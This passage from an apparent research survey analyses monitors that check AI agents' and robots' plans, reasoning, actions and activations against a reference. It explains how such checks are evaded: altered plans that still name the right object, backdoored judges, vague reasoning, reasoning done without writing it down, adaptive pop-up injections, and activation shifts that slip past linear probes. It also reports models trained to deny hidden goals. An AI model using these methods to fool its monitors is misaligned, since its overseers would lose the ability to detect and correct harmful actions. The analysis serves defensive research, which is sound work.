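In the main test, the attacker edits the plan after the model writes it and before the model acts on it. The basic attack replaces the object with a random one from the list. A more careful attacker can also correct the direction words to match the arm's real motion, or mention the right object again in the altered plan. The table gives the AUC of the whole score and of the two parts of it that changed most.

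| Attack on the plan | Object part | Direction part | Whole score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.996 |
| Wrong object, direction corrected | 1.000 | 0.223 | 0.991 |
| Wrong object, right one also mentioned | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| Wrong object, both changes | 0.492 | 0.223 | 0.259 |

All the detection comes from the object part, so an attacker can reduce the monitor to guessing by mentioning the right object. The last row is worse than guessing because the attacker also edited the direction words to fit, which made the altered plans look more consistent than the unedited harmless ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, the monitor caught 1.3% of the altered plans.

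Trinh and colleagues then ran the attack on the robot in operation, and detection fell from 98.9% to 5.5%, as noted above. The attacker only had to mention the right object, and the monitor then flagged attacked runs slightly less often than harmless ones (6.3%). Measured by task success, the attack did as much damage as before, lowering the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

This result is strong, but it applies to a weak monitor. A check that searches for object names can't tell "pick up the tomato sauce" from "pick up the milk next to the tomato sauce", though a language model reading the same plan probably could. Trinh and colleagues describe the result as a ceiling for monitors that match object names, not as proof that every consistency check must fail.

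The 8-point drop is also small for an attack that tells the robot to pick up the wrong thing, probably because the robot hardly uses its plan. When Trinh and colleagues left the plan empty, the robot completed 92.7% of its tasks, against 93.0% with a plan. When they shuffled the plan, it completed 95.5%. The robot doesn't need a correct plan, although a wrong one can apparently mislead it a little. The empty plan is an unusual input for this model, and with twelve groups of runs the comparison could have missed an effect of a few points. Even so, the plan that such a monitor reads has little to do with how the arm moves.

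### Why altered images pass without any adaptation

Attacks on the camera image did far more damage, and the monitor missed most of them even though the attacker did not try to evade it. The fast gradient sign method, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, cut task success from 93.0% to 55.8%. The monitor's AUC was 0.551, and at a false-positive rate of 10% it flagged 19% of the attacks. With changes four times as large, task success fell to 25.8% and the AUC rose only to 0.637.

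Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the order of computation. A vision network processes the image first, and both the plan and the action depend on its output. Suppose some altered pixels make the tomato sauce appear to the left of where it is. The plan will be to move left, the arm will move left, and the two will agree. Similarly, in image classification, two related networks often made the same mistake.

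The mechanism in that explanation would defeat a monitor that really compared the plan with the motion, but a simpler explanation probably applies to the monitor they built. The attacker changed the image but not the instruction, and the model can copy the words "tomato sauce" from the instruction whatever the camera shows. The wording of the plans changed considerably under attack, but their similarity in meaning stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 on a standard measure, where 1 means the same.

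They also give a bound on how much the monitor could ever notice. The average score on ordinary runs was 0.867, and they state that an attack on the image can't shift this average by more than

1 − 0.867 = 0.133.

The 0.133 bound follows from arithmetic only when the average rises, since the score can't go above 1. A suspicious plan has a low score, and the formula allows the average to fall by more than that. The bound therefore depends on the argument that plan and action shift together, and Trinh and colleagues label it as descriptive. Their measurements are better evidence. Across all the altered and noisy images they tried, the average moved by at most 0.022, while naming the wrong object lowers a plan's score by 0.5.

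Comparing the plan and action more accurately would not solve this problem, because the two agree. The monitor would need information that doesn't come from the altered image, such as a reading from a second sensor or a plan made only from trusted input.

### Adding a check on the motion

Trinh and colleagues next combined the plan score with a measure of how unusual the arm's motion was. At each step t the combined monitor computes

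sₜ = α(1 − φₜ) + (1 − α)ψₜ,

where φₜ is the plan score and ψₜ is the share of motions in ordinary runs of the same task that were less unusual than this one. The weight α runs from 0 (motion only) to 1 (plan only). The robot stops as soon as sₜ passes the threshold.

In an early comparison, the robot completed 24.6 percentage points more of its tasks under attack with the equally weighted combination than with the plan score alone, but the improvement came from the plan-only monitor's poor threshold. With that threshold fixed at 0.7, the monitor stopped 40% to 67% of harmless runs, against a target of 8%, and each stop counted as a failed task. Trinh and colleagues left the improvement out of their main results.

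In a separate test, the threshold of 0.7 had caught every attack with no false alarms. That test probably averaged the score over a whole run, while the robot's monitor could raise an alarm at any step. A run can last 300 steps. If each step had an independent 0.2% chance of a false alarm, about 45% of harmless runs of that length would contain at least one. Any monitor that checks a long task action by action has the same problem.

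For the fairer comparison, they aimed for false alarms on 8% of harmless runs at every weight. They used a ten-step version of the image attack, again with a limit of 8/255, and it cut task success to 49.8%. The third column of the table follows from their figures.

| Monitor | Harmless runs flagged | Failed runs under attack that it flagged | Tasks completed under attack with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
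| Plan only | 3.7% | 6% | 48.8% |
| Motion only | 3.5% | 24% | 42.2% |
| Equal weights | 8.5% | 40% | 42.2% |

They conclude that no combination raised task success above the 49.8% of an unprotected robot. As they acknowledge, none could have, because an alarm ends the run and the run then counts as a failure. The share of failing runs that the monitor stops is more informative, especially if a failing robot could hurt someone. At nearly the same false-positive rate, the motion check stopped about four times as many of these runs as the plan check. The 40% in the last row came with more than twice as many false alarms, so it doesn't show that adding the plan helped.

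The motion check also did better against an informed attacker, though the attack was fairly mild. Trinh and colleagues modified the image attack to penalize unusual motions and tested the equal-weights monitor against it on two sets of tasks. On tasks that vary the object, the AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.669 and the share of runs flagged from 14% to about 7%. On tasks that vary the layout, the AUC fell from 0.903 to 0.790, and the share flagged didn't clearly fall. Each figure comes from 150 runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

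On the object tasks, the attack that avoided unusual motions reduced task success to around 50%, compared with 68% for the attack that ignored the monitor. An extra constraint shouldn't make an attack more harmful, so the attack that ignored the monitor was probably well short of the strongest possible. A longer search, or one that also targeted the plan score, might lower the AUC further.

### Comparing thoughts with actions, and both with the request

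Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, applied a more thorough check to language-model agents. Their adversary has trained the agent and planted a backdoor, such as making a database agent delete rows whenever the user's instruction contains the word "update". At each step, the agent writes a thought and then takes an action.

The defence, ReAgent, makes two comparisons. At every step, a language model checks whether the action fits the thought. When the task is finished, the model uses all the thoughts, but not the actions, to reconstruct the instruction behind them, then checks whether it matches what the user asked for.

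The idea is to leave the adversary no way to avoid detection. If only the action is harmful, it won't match the thought, and if the thought describes the harmful action too, the harm should appear in the reconstructed instruction. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of backdoor on three tasks, with agents built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The table gives the range across the three.

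| Task | Backdoor | Attacks that got through | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Action only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Operating system | Thought and action | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| Database | Action only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Database | Thought and action | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Online shopping | Action only | 10–48% | 12–22% |
| Online shopping | Thought and action | 12–37% | 16–24% |

With the stronger GPT-4o on the operating-system task, 12% of attacks got through and the false-positive rate was 6%. In one test, asking the model to explain its verdicts reduced false positives from 38% to 6%, and slightly fewer attacks got through.

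None of these figures comes from a test against an informed attacker. Li and colleagues took both backdoors from earlier work, and nobody trained an agent to pass ReAgent's two comparisons. The results measure how often existing backdoors happened to be inconsistent, much like the early results for detectors of adversarial images.

An informed attacker would have at least two openings. The first is that ReAgent's argument works only if both comparisons are exact. If the action matched the thoughts exactly, and the thoughts matched the request exactly, the action would have to match the request. In practice both judgements are loose. Suppose the agent that pays three invoices has the thought, at the last step, to pay the third invoice with the account details on file, but then sends the money to the attacker's account. Both comparisons may pass, because the action is a payment for the third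 invoice, as the thought describes, and the instruction reconstructed from the thoughts is to pay three invoices.

Making the judgements stricter causes more false alarms. Some of ReAgent's false alarms arose because the user had written "below $40.00" and the reconstruction had "within my price range". A judge that accepts this difference may also accept a deliberately vague thought.

An adversary could also exploit ReAgent's default of using the agent's own model as the judge. Li and colleagues assume that a backdoored model can still analyse text, since it would otherwise be useless to its buyers. But their adversary controls the training, and could include examples that teach the model to answer "consistent" whenever the trigger appears. The judge would often see the trigger, because it reads the user's instruction. Using a separate model as the judge would avoid this, but it would add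 another model to run and trust.

The shopping backdoor can do harm without violating the invariant. Whenever the user asks for sneakers, the agent buys Adidas. Li and colleagues list this as hard to detect because the purchase still satisfies the request. In one example where ReAgent did catch it, the reconstructed instruction named the brand and the user's instruction did not. An agent trained to give an ordinary reason for its choice, such as good reviews, might produce no such mismatch. The user would then have to run an honest agent and compare what the two bought.

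The defence also comes too late to prevent damage, because ReAgent reconstructs the instruction only after the agent has finished. If an agent says it will delete the rows and then deletes them, ReAgent catches it after the rows are gone.

Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent doesn't receive the agent's explanations. This keeps the agent from using them to persuade the monitor, but it also removes evidence that might expose a careless attacker.

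### Does the adversary need to write its reasoning down?

When the model itself is the adversary, how hard it is to fake an innocent plan depends on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning to do the harm. Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before the answer or action. If the model needs that text in the way a person needs paper for long division, leaving out the harmful part would make it worse at doing the harm. If it can do the same work without writing, the plan can contain whatever the monitor accepts.

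*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reading a model's chain of thought offers a real chance to spot an intention to misbehave. It also warns that this chance may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

The robot model DeepThinkVLA does almost as well with an empty plan, so a version of it that pursued some other goal could write any plan. Trinh and colleagues also tested RD-VLA, a robot model that reasons through twelve passes of an internal loop and completes 89.2% of its tasks. It writes no plan for a monitor to read.

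Language models depend on written reasoning much more than these robots do, at least for hard problems. To write reasoning that hides a harmful intention, a model must be able to do the relevant thinking without writing it down and to control what it does write. The evidence on control was encouraging in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning.

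Both abilities now seem to be growing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later study from OpenAI, traced them to different stages of development. Models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better after their initial training or have certain design changes. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase control over what a model writes. The study describes the two abilities as imperfect proxies for a monitor's performance, but predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models improve.

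If that is right, the cost of an innocent plan falls without anyone trying to lower it. Better prediction of text is what developers aim for in initial training anyway. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, makes this argument from published results and wants every leading laboratory to report how the two are related in its own models. (Perplexity is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

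The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, has found the same trend. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

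According to a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. The tests also found that models still struggle to keep specified content out of their reasoning when the reasoning is very long.

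A model that can solve a maths problem without writing out its reasoning may not be able to plan a theft that way. But the comparison suggests that the more thinking a harmful act requires, the harder it is for a model to carry it out while writing an innocent plan. Swapping an account number on an invoice takes almost no thought, so a check on written reasoning would probably make it no harder. A long intrusion into an unfamiliar network, with many failures to learn from, might still be too much to manage without notes. A monitor that reads the plan should therefore be most useful against complicated harm, but it will become less useful there as models manage more without writing.

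Developers might be able to use training to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. The reward uses no monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to get past one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning, and all three became easier to monitor. The models' reasoning also became more consistent with their output.

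Greater consistency should reduce false alarms, because honest runs would break the invariant less often, but it is less clear whether it would expose a model that chooses its words carefully. The reward depends on whether the text predicts the output, and innocent-sounding words can predict a harmful output. If a model always wrote "back up the customer list" before stealing it, the phrase would predict the theft for anyone who knew what it meant, but a monitor comparing the plan with the action would classify both as a backup.

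## Does it help if the adversary cannot change the reference?

A monitor that compares actions with a plan is of little use if the system under attack wrote the plan. A reference that the adversary can't change should be more useful. For the consistency checks that electricity grids run on their meters, the mathematics is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much such a reference helps.

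A power grid's control centre estimates the state of the grid from meter readings, such as the power flowing along each line. In the usual simplified model, the state consists of the voltage angle at each bus (a point where lines meet). The grid has more meters than state variables, so the control centre can check whether the readings agree. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011, extending a 2009 paper) showed that an attacker who knows the layout of the grid can falsify readings by any amount and still pass this check.

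The model is

z = Hx + e,

where z lists the m readings, x the n state variables and e the measurement errors. H is a matrix that gives the effect of each state variable on each reading. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, and raises an alarm if the remaining disagreement, called the residual, is too large:

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ.

Suppose the attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some c, the readings look exactly as they would if the true state were x + c. The best estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

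(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

This is the residual the control centre would have seen without the attack. Lowering τ doesn't help, because unaltered readings with the same errors would then set off the alarm too.

For example, suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity and all read 10. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average. An attacker who shifts all three readings to 12 moves the estimate to 12 and leaves a residual of 0. If the operator protects one meter, the attacker can only produce the readings 12, 12 and 10. Their average is 11.33, and the residual is

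√(0.67² + 0.67² + 1.33²) ≈ 1.63.

One trustworthy meter is enough here because there is only one quantity to estimate. In general, let H_P be the rows of H that belong to protected meters. The attacker can't change those readings, so a hidden attack needs a nonzero c for which

H_P c = 0.

No such c exists exactly when H_P has full column rank, that is, when the protected readings alone determine every state variable. *Protection Placement for State Estimation Measurement Data Integrity* (2018) uses this condition to define perfect protection. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* likewise concludes that protecting a basic set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks.

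To determine n variables, the operator must protect at least n readings, or about 300 of the 1,122 in a standard 300-bus test grid. The operator could then estimate the state from the protected readings alone and skip the comparison, although the other meters would still help average out errors.

Attackers need far fewer meters. In the same test model, Liu and colleagues found that changing 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into a chosen state variable. Each reading depends on only a few nearby buses, so a false value at one bus has to fit only a few readings.

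An operator who can't protect everything can still protect the variables that matter most. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) gives the condition for a chosen set of variables D:

rank(H_P) = rank(H_P without the columns for D) + the number of variables in D.

If it holds, no change to the other variables can hide a change to D from the protected meters.

These attacks are harder to carry out on a real grid. The attacker has to know H, which changes whenever equipment fails or is taken out for maintenance. The attacker also has to alter readings that often come from guarded substations. The linear model is also an approximation, and Liu and colleagues expect attacks based on it to have less effect on large grids.

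### Small errors that add up

Untampered readings contain errors, so τ can't be zero, and the attacker can still shift the estimate slightly when one meter is protected. If τ is 1 in the three-meter example, the attacker can raise the other two readings by up to 1.22 without setting off the alarm, which moves the estimate by up to 0.82. Without the protected meter, the attacker could move the estimate by any amount.

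Small errors can add up over many checks. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, studied this in a room-sized water treatment plant. Their attacker knew the monitor's model, test and threshold, and always stayed below the threshold, so the detection rate was 0% by definition. They therefore measured how fast the attacker could push the plant toward danger, and compared this with the average time between false alarms.

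Their monitor predicted each reading from a model of the plant and from earlier readings. The attacker couldn't change the model, but the earlier readings included the attacker's false ones. Once the monitor accepted a slightly wrong water level, it used that level to predict the next one.

The simplest test raises an alarm when the difference r between a reading and its prediction reaches τ. An attacker can report a value just under τ away from the prediction at every step. A test called CUSUM keeps a running total S instead:

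new S = max(0, old S + |r| − δ),

and raises an alarm when S exceeds its threshold. The operator sets δ above the average prediction error, so S stays near zero in normal operation. An attacker can use up the threshold once, but after that can add only δ per step.

CUSUM did much better than the simple test on a water tank. The attacker reported a level that rose more slowly than the real one, and the tank would overflow if the real level got 0.3 metres above the reported one. With the simple test, the attacker could cause an overflow unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. CUSUM prevented an overflow with a threshold that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues measured false alarms over eight hours, so that rate is based on only about three.

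Improving the model helped less when the attacker targeted the water's acidity. A pH below 5 would damage the plant's filters. The attacker could lower the pH that far undetected in under 3 minutes against two simpler models, and in just over 5 minutes against the most detailed one.

### A plan made before the agent reads anything

A language-model agent also receives data from people who may be hostile, since the emails and web pages it reads can contain prompt injections. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, propose making the plan where such text can't reach it. PlanGuard works as follows:

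1. A separate planner receives the user's request and the list of available tools, but nothing from outside. It writes a set of permitted actions, each consisting of a tool and its parameters.
2. The agent works on the request as usual, and PlanGuard intercepts each tool call before it runs.
3. The first stage compares the call with the permitted actions. If the call matches one exactly, it runs. If the plan doesn't include the tool at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
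4. If the plan includes the tool but with different parameters, a second stage asks a language model whether the difference is harmless, as between "last_week" and "lastweek". This model receives the request, the plan, the proposed call and the agent's written reasoning.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools. They configured the agent to obey instructions it found in tool results, so that the model's own resistance to attacks wouldn't inflate PlanGuard's results. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero. The first stage alone also stopped every attack, but it wrongly blocked 27% of harmless cases in one part of the test and 38% in the other. Adding the second stage reduced these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

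A success rate of zero is expected when an attack needs a tool that isn't in the plan, because the planner never sees the attacker's text and so the text can't add a tool. Knowing how PlanGuard works doesn't change that. This reasoning doesn't cover attacks that misuse a tool already in the plan. Gong and Deng name these as one of the two kinds of attack that PlanGuard should stop, but they report no separate results for them. They also argue that PlanGuard would resist attackers who know how it works, but they don't test this.

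An attack that changes only the parameters goes to the second stage, which does read text that the attacker can influence, because the agent writes both the parameters and its reasoning after reading the email or web page. Gong and Deng reply that the attacker would have to make the agent copy misleading text into a parameter, and that fields such as dates and amounts reject extra text. But the body of an email is a parameter that accepts any text, and the agent's reasoning is also free text. PlanGuard could withhold the reasoning from the second stage, as Anthropic does with its coding monitor, though the second stage might then misjudge more harmless differences.

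Even if nobody could mislead the second stage, it would sometimes lack the facts it needs. Gong and Deng give the example of a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in an email. The planner can work out that a payment is needed, but it never sees the email, which contains the amount and the account number. In the earlier example of the company with three invoices, an outsider who sent a false invoice could get paid through an action that the plan permits. This is like a grid in which no protected meter depends on the variable under attack. The company's register of suppliers would provide the missing reference, as long as the outsider couldn't edit it.

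### Proving what an injection adds

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a safe plan to prove what certain monitors can guarantee. The proofs compare an agent with a hypothetical agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys text from outsiders.

An agent leaks a pair of secrets if the attacker can send the same inputs for both and observe something different depending on which secret the agent holds. The agent is *relatively secure* if the twin can leak every pair that the agent can, possibly in response to different inputs.

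Information that the task gives away anyway therefore doesn't count as a leak. Suppose a user has the agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an email tricks the agent into sending the calendar, the agent is still relatively secure, since a genuine request would have got the same reply. But if an email makes the agent send a password reset code it also holds, the agent is insecure, because no email would make the twin send the code.

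The main theorem is about a monitor that, when the agent first reads outside text, permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call. Dongol proves that the agent is then relatively secure for any plan and any way the model might mistake text for instructions. The proof assumes that each injected instruction makes only one call, and that neither secrets nor the monitor's answers affect when the model obeys.

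Dongol also gives verdicts on 25 small example agents. Ten are secure against at least the attack Dongol modelled, nine leak, and the security of the other six depends on further conditions, such as whether the attacker can see refused calls. Claude Code helped write the proofs, about 31,600 lines in all, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them. The table gives some of the verdicts.

| What the agent and monitor do | Verdict |
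|---|---|
| The agent summarises an email and keeps its web access | Leaks |
| The agent summarises an email and loses web access on reading it | Secure |
| The agent may send one message, and sends it before reading the email | Secure |
| The agent may send one message, and plans to send it after reading the email | Leaks |
| The user approves use of the sending tool | Leaks |
| The user approves the exact message | Secure if the attacker can't observe timing |
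| The software marks outside text as untrusted | Leaks unless the model respects the marking |

The timing problem arises because an injected message goes out only if it's identical to the approved one. If the agent's secret matches the approved message, the message goes out a step early. An attacker who can time messages precisely could learn whether the secret matches.

The proofs behind these guarantees also assume that every tool call and every read of outside text goes through the monitor, and that outsiders cannot write to any source the agent treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers therefore can't be treated as trusted. The proofs don't cover tools whose answers depend on the question, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

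The basic definition can also accept a serious leak. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret and learn whether the guess was right. An injection that sends the whole secret then counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets, some guess would tell them apart. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules this out, and the monitor that withdraws tools meets it.

For the company that pays invoices, the biggest limitation is that the framework covers only leaks. If an injection makes the agent pay the wrong account without revealing anything secret, the framework doesn't count this as a failure.

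### Harm that stays on a permitted path

Research on conventional programs has measured how much harm an attacker can do within a fixed set of permitted steps. Control-flow integrity defends against attackers who exploit a bug to rewrite a program's memory. It uses a map of permitted jumps between parts of the program's code, and stops the program if it makes any other jump. Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015), in *Control-Flow Bending*, examined the strictest possible map, which permits a jump only if some normal run of the program makes it. They knew of no way to build such a map, so they checked by hand that every jump in their attacks also occurs in normal use.

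The main weakness is that the monitor checks each jump against the map separately. If two parts of a program, A and C, both call function B, the map must include returns from B to both. An attacker can then enter B from A and return to C, which no normal run would do, using only permitted jumps. The system-call monitor pH had a similar weakness because it examined only short sequences of calls.

A *shadow stack* fixes this particular problem by keeping a protected record of where each call came from, so B can return only to its actual caller. The table shows how many of six real programs remained vulnerable to each kind of attack, assuming the attacker could rewrite the program's memory at one moment.

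| What the attacker can do | Strictest map | Strictest map with shadow stack |
|---|---|---|
| Read secrets from the program's memory | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Run any computation inside the program | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Do anything the program has permission to do | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The assumption about memory favours the attacker. For one known bug in the Apache web server, Carlini and colleagues found that control-flow integrity would have stopped the attacker before they gained the assumed access to memory.

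Many of the attacks that survive use permitted functions with harmful data. For example, most of the programs used the standard version of printf, a function that formats text. An attacker who controls its inputs can make it perform any computation. A map of jumps can't catch this because it doesn't check the data.

With the shadow stack, an attacker who took over one of the request-handling processes in the web server nginx apparently couldn't start other programs. Only the server's master process does that, and no permitted path leads from the request-handling code to the code that starts programs, so studying the map wouldn't help the attacker. A fixed reference is most useful in cases like this, where no combination of permitted steps does the harm. PlanGuard's first stage protects in the same way when the plan contains no tool that could do what the attacker wants.

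### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Removing dangerous actions can also stop the agent from doing its job. If the monitor withdraws the sending tool whenever the agent reads an email, the agent can't reply to that email. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the twin loses the tool too. Even a monitor that refuses every call counts as secure, so Dongol recommends checking separately whether the agent can complete its tasks.

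An agent that handles emails one at a time can get its tools back by starting a fresh session for each email, provided that this clears everything the model retains from the earlier text. Alternatively, the user can approve each exact message, which makes her approval part of the reference. This protects her only if she reads what she approves, and in Anthropic's experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

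Web browsing is especially hard to plan. If a user asks an agent to find the cheapest 55-inch television in an online shop, nobody can list the right clicks before seeing the pages. A planner could permit clicking in general, but then the parameters of almost every action would differ from the plan, and PlanGuard would have to leave the decision to its second stage.

Defences for web agents therefore tend to examine the page or the agent's actions while the agent works, so the attacker has some influence over their input. Dongol notes that in 2025 adaptive attacks got past twelve published text-based defences against prompt injection and related attacks, although the papers on most of them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

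In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on web agents. Their attacker controls a pop-up on an otherwise ordinary page and tries to make the agent log in to a false site, grant a permission or download a file. The informed version knows how the defence works but doesn't have its weights. It can use the defence's responses to revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds. An attack counts as successful only if the harmful action happens before any alarm.

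Zhang and colleagues tested agents that receive a screenshot along with a list of the page's buttons and fields, and agents that receive only a screenshot. On average, informed attacks succeeded 91.99% of the time against 11 defences for the first kind of agent and 91.87% against 10 defences for the second. It is hard to judge the effect of adapting from these averages, because most of the defences barely reduced the success of fixed attacks. The table shows the three defences that made a clear difference for at least one kind of agent.

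| Defence | Screenshot and page elements: fixed attack | Informed attack | Screenshot only: fixed attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | | 92.0% | |
| SnapGuard, mostly a check on how visually complex the page is | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, a check of each action against the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of cautious behaviour in the agent's prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

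SnapGuard performed best until the attacker adapted. Much of its success against fixed attacks came from plain borders in the screenshots and from the attacker's sparse landing pages. The informed attacker could change the background, and the fixed attacks apparently did badly for reasons unrelated to their intended harm.

DeAction comes closest to the monitors in this section. Its reference is the user's task, which the attacker can't change, but the guard also receives the current screenshot and a summary of what has happened so far. A pop-up can make a harmful click look like a necessary step in the task. The guard did better against permission requests, which were easier to recognise as unrelated to the task. On pages with these requests, informed attacks on the agent that receives page elements succeeded 43.3% of the time.

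That protection came with many false alarms. DeAction interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs (72%) by this agent and still let most informed attacks through. It interrupted 5 of 60 harmless runs by the agent with only screenshots. Zhang and colleagues had replaced DeAction's original model with the same 8-billion-parameter model that ran the agents, so DeAction might do better with a stronger model.

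Attackers may not need access to the agent they want to attack. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked against one agent and tried them, unchanged, on two others protected by the same defences. On average, these attacks succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time, depending on the agent and what it received.

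## Does checking internal activations against the output survive?

An attacker who plants text on a web page chooses words that a model reads but can't directly set the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Some monitors therefore compare the model's words or actions with a reading of its activations.

The usual tool is a linear probe. It takes the activations at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word), which form a vector h of several thousand numbers, and computes the score

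s = w·h + b.

The product w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Developers set w and b by training on labelled examples, such as true and false statements. The monitor raises an alarm when s passes a threshold τ. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed h. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that their probes, which are somewhat more complex than a linear one, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model checking the same text.

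In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect when a model makes a statement it believes to be false. To monitor an agent, they add a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compare the probe's scores. If "No" looks like a lie, the monitor flags the action. The agent doesn't choose the answer, so it can affect the result only through its activations.

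A probe can also check whether a model is still working on the task it was given. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, record the activations after the model reads the user's request, and again after it also reads an outside document. Their probe examines the difference:

h(request and document) − h(request).

An ordinary document should leave the model's task unchanged, while a prompt injection should change it. As with PlanGuard's plan, the attacker can't alter the part of the check that comes from the request alone. On six models, linear probes reached an AUC of at least 0.99, although the training data contained no malicious instructions. One probe could distinguish a question addressed to the model from the same question worked into ordinary prose. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 cases, the AUC was 0.934, and retraining raised it to 0.989. The injected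 instructions came from existing collections and another model, so these figures don't cover attacks designed to evade the probes.

### Detection rates at low false-positive rates

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe for detecting falsification by agents, but the probe caught less than a fifth of the cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The table compares it with a probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues and the one Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests.

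| What the probe looked for | False-positive rate | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| False denial of a hidden goal, to a business customer | 2% | 94% |
| The same denial, to a customer on the free tier | 2% | 2% |
| Falsification by an agent | 2% | 56.8% |
| Falsification by an agent | 1% | 18.9% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 0.7% | 91.4% |
| Such requests from an automated red team | 0.7% | 57.5% |

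The 0.7% is for ordinary prompts. The same probe flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about security, which are much harder to tell from attacks.

None of these rows involves an informed adversary. Kramár and colleagues call their red teaming adaptive, but each attack in the final test set came from a single attempt, with no feedback from the probe. In *AgentDecept*, the agents ran on Gemini, while the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe had no access to Gemini's activations, so it could detect only what GLM-4.7-Flash picked up from the text.

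The first two rows concern a single model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free-tier customers, it behaved as it had before training. They suggest that in its free-tier role the model in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe worked correctly but missed the goal, because it checks only whether the model believes what it says. The probes are also not meant to detect statements that are true but misleading.

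Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. Their best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On eight models with hidden goals, however, a probe did no better than a simple measure of how likely the model was to admit the lie when asked (median AUC of 0.908 against 0.913). These models apparently hid little when asked a follow-up question, but an adversary that had prepared for the monitor might hide more.

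### How far the activations have to move

Suppose a harmful action gets a score 3 above the threshold, and the weight vector w has length 2. To pass, the activations have to move so that w·h falls by 3. The shortest such shift points directly against w:

δ = −3w / ‖w‖², which has length 3/2 = 1.5.

The shift might also change what the model does. For small shifts, the change in the output is approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix with one row for each part of the output. Each row gives the direction in which the activations must move to raise that part fastest. The adversary wants to lower the score without changing the output, so it needs

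w·δ = −3 and Jδ = 0.

Directions that can be built by adding multiples of the rows of J form their span. Split w into a part inside the span and a part w⊥ at right angles to it. A shift against w⊥ lowers the score and, to first order, leaves the output unchanged. The shortest one that passes has length

3 / ‖w⊥‖ = 1.5 / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between w and the span. At 90 degrees, the harmful output places no extra burden on the adversary, and the length is 1.5. At 30 degrees it is 3, and at 6 degrees it is about 14. If w lies entirely within the span, no shift works, and the adversary can pass only by changing the output. A probe on a direction that the output doesn't depend on is therefore cheap to satisfy, however accurate it is on ordinary cases.

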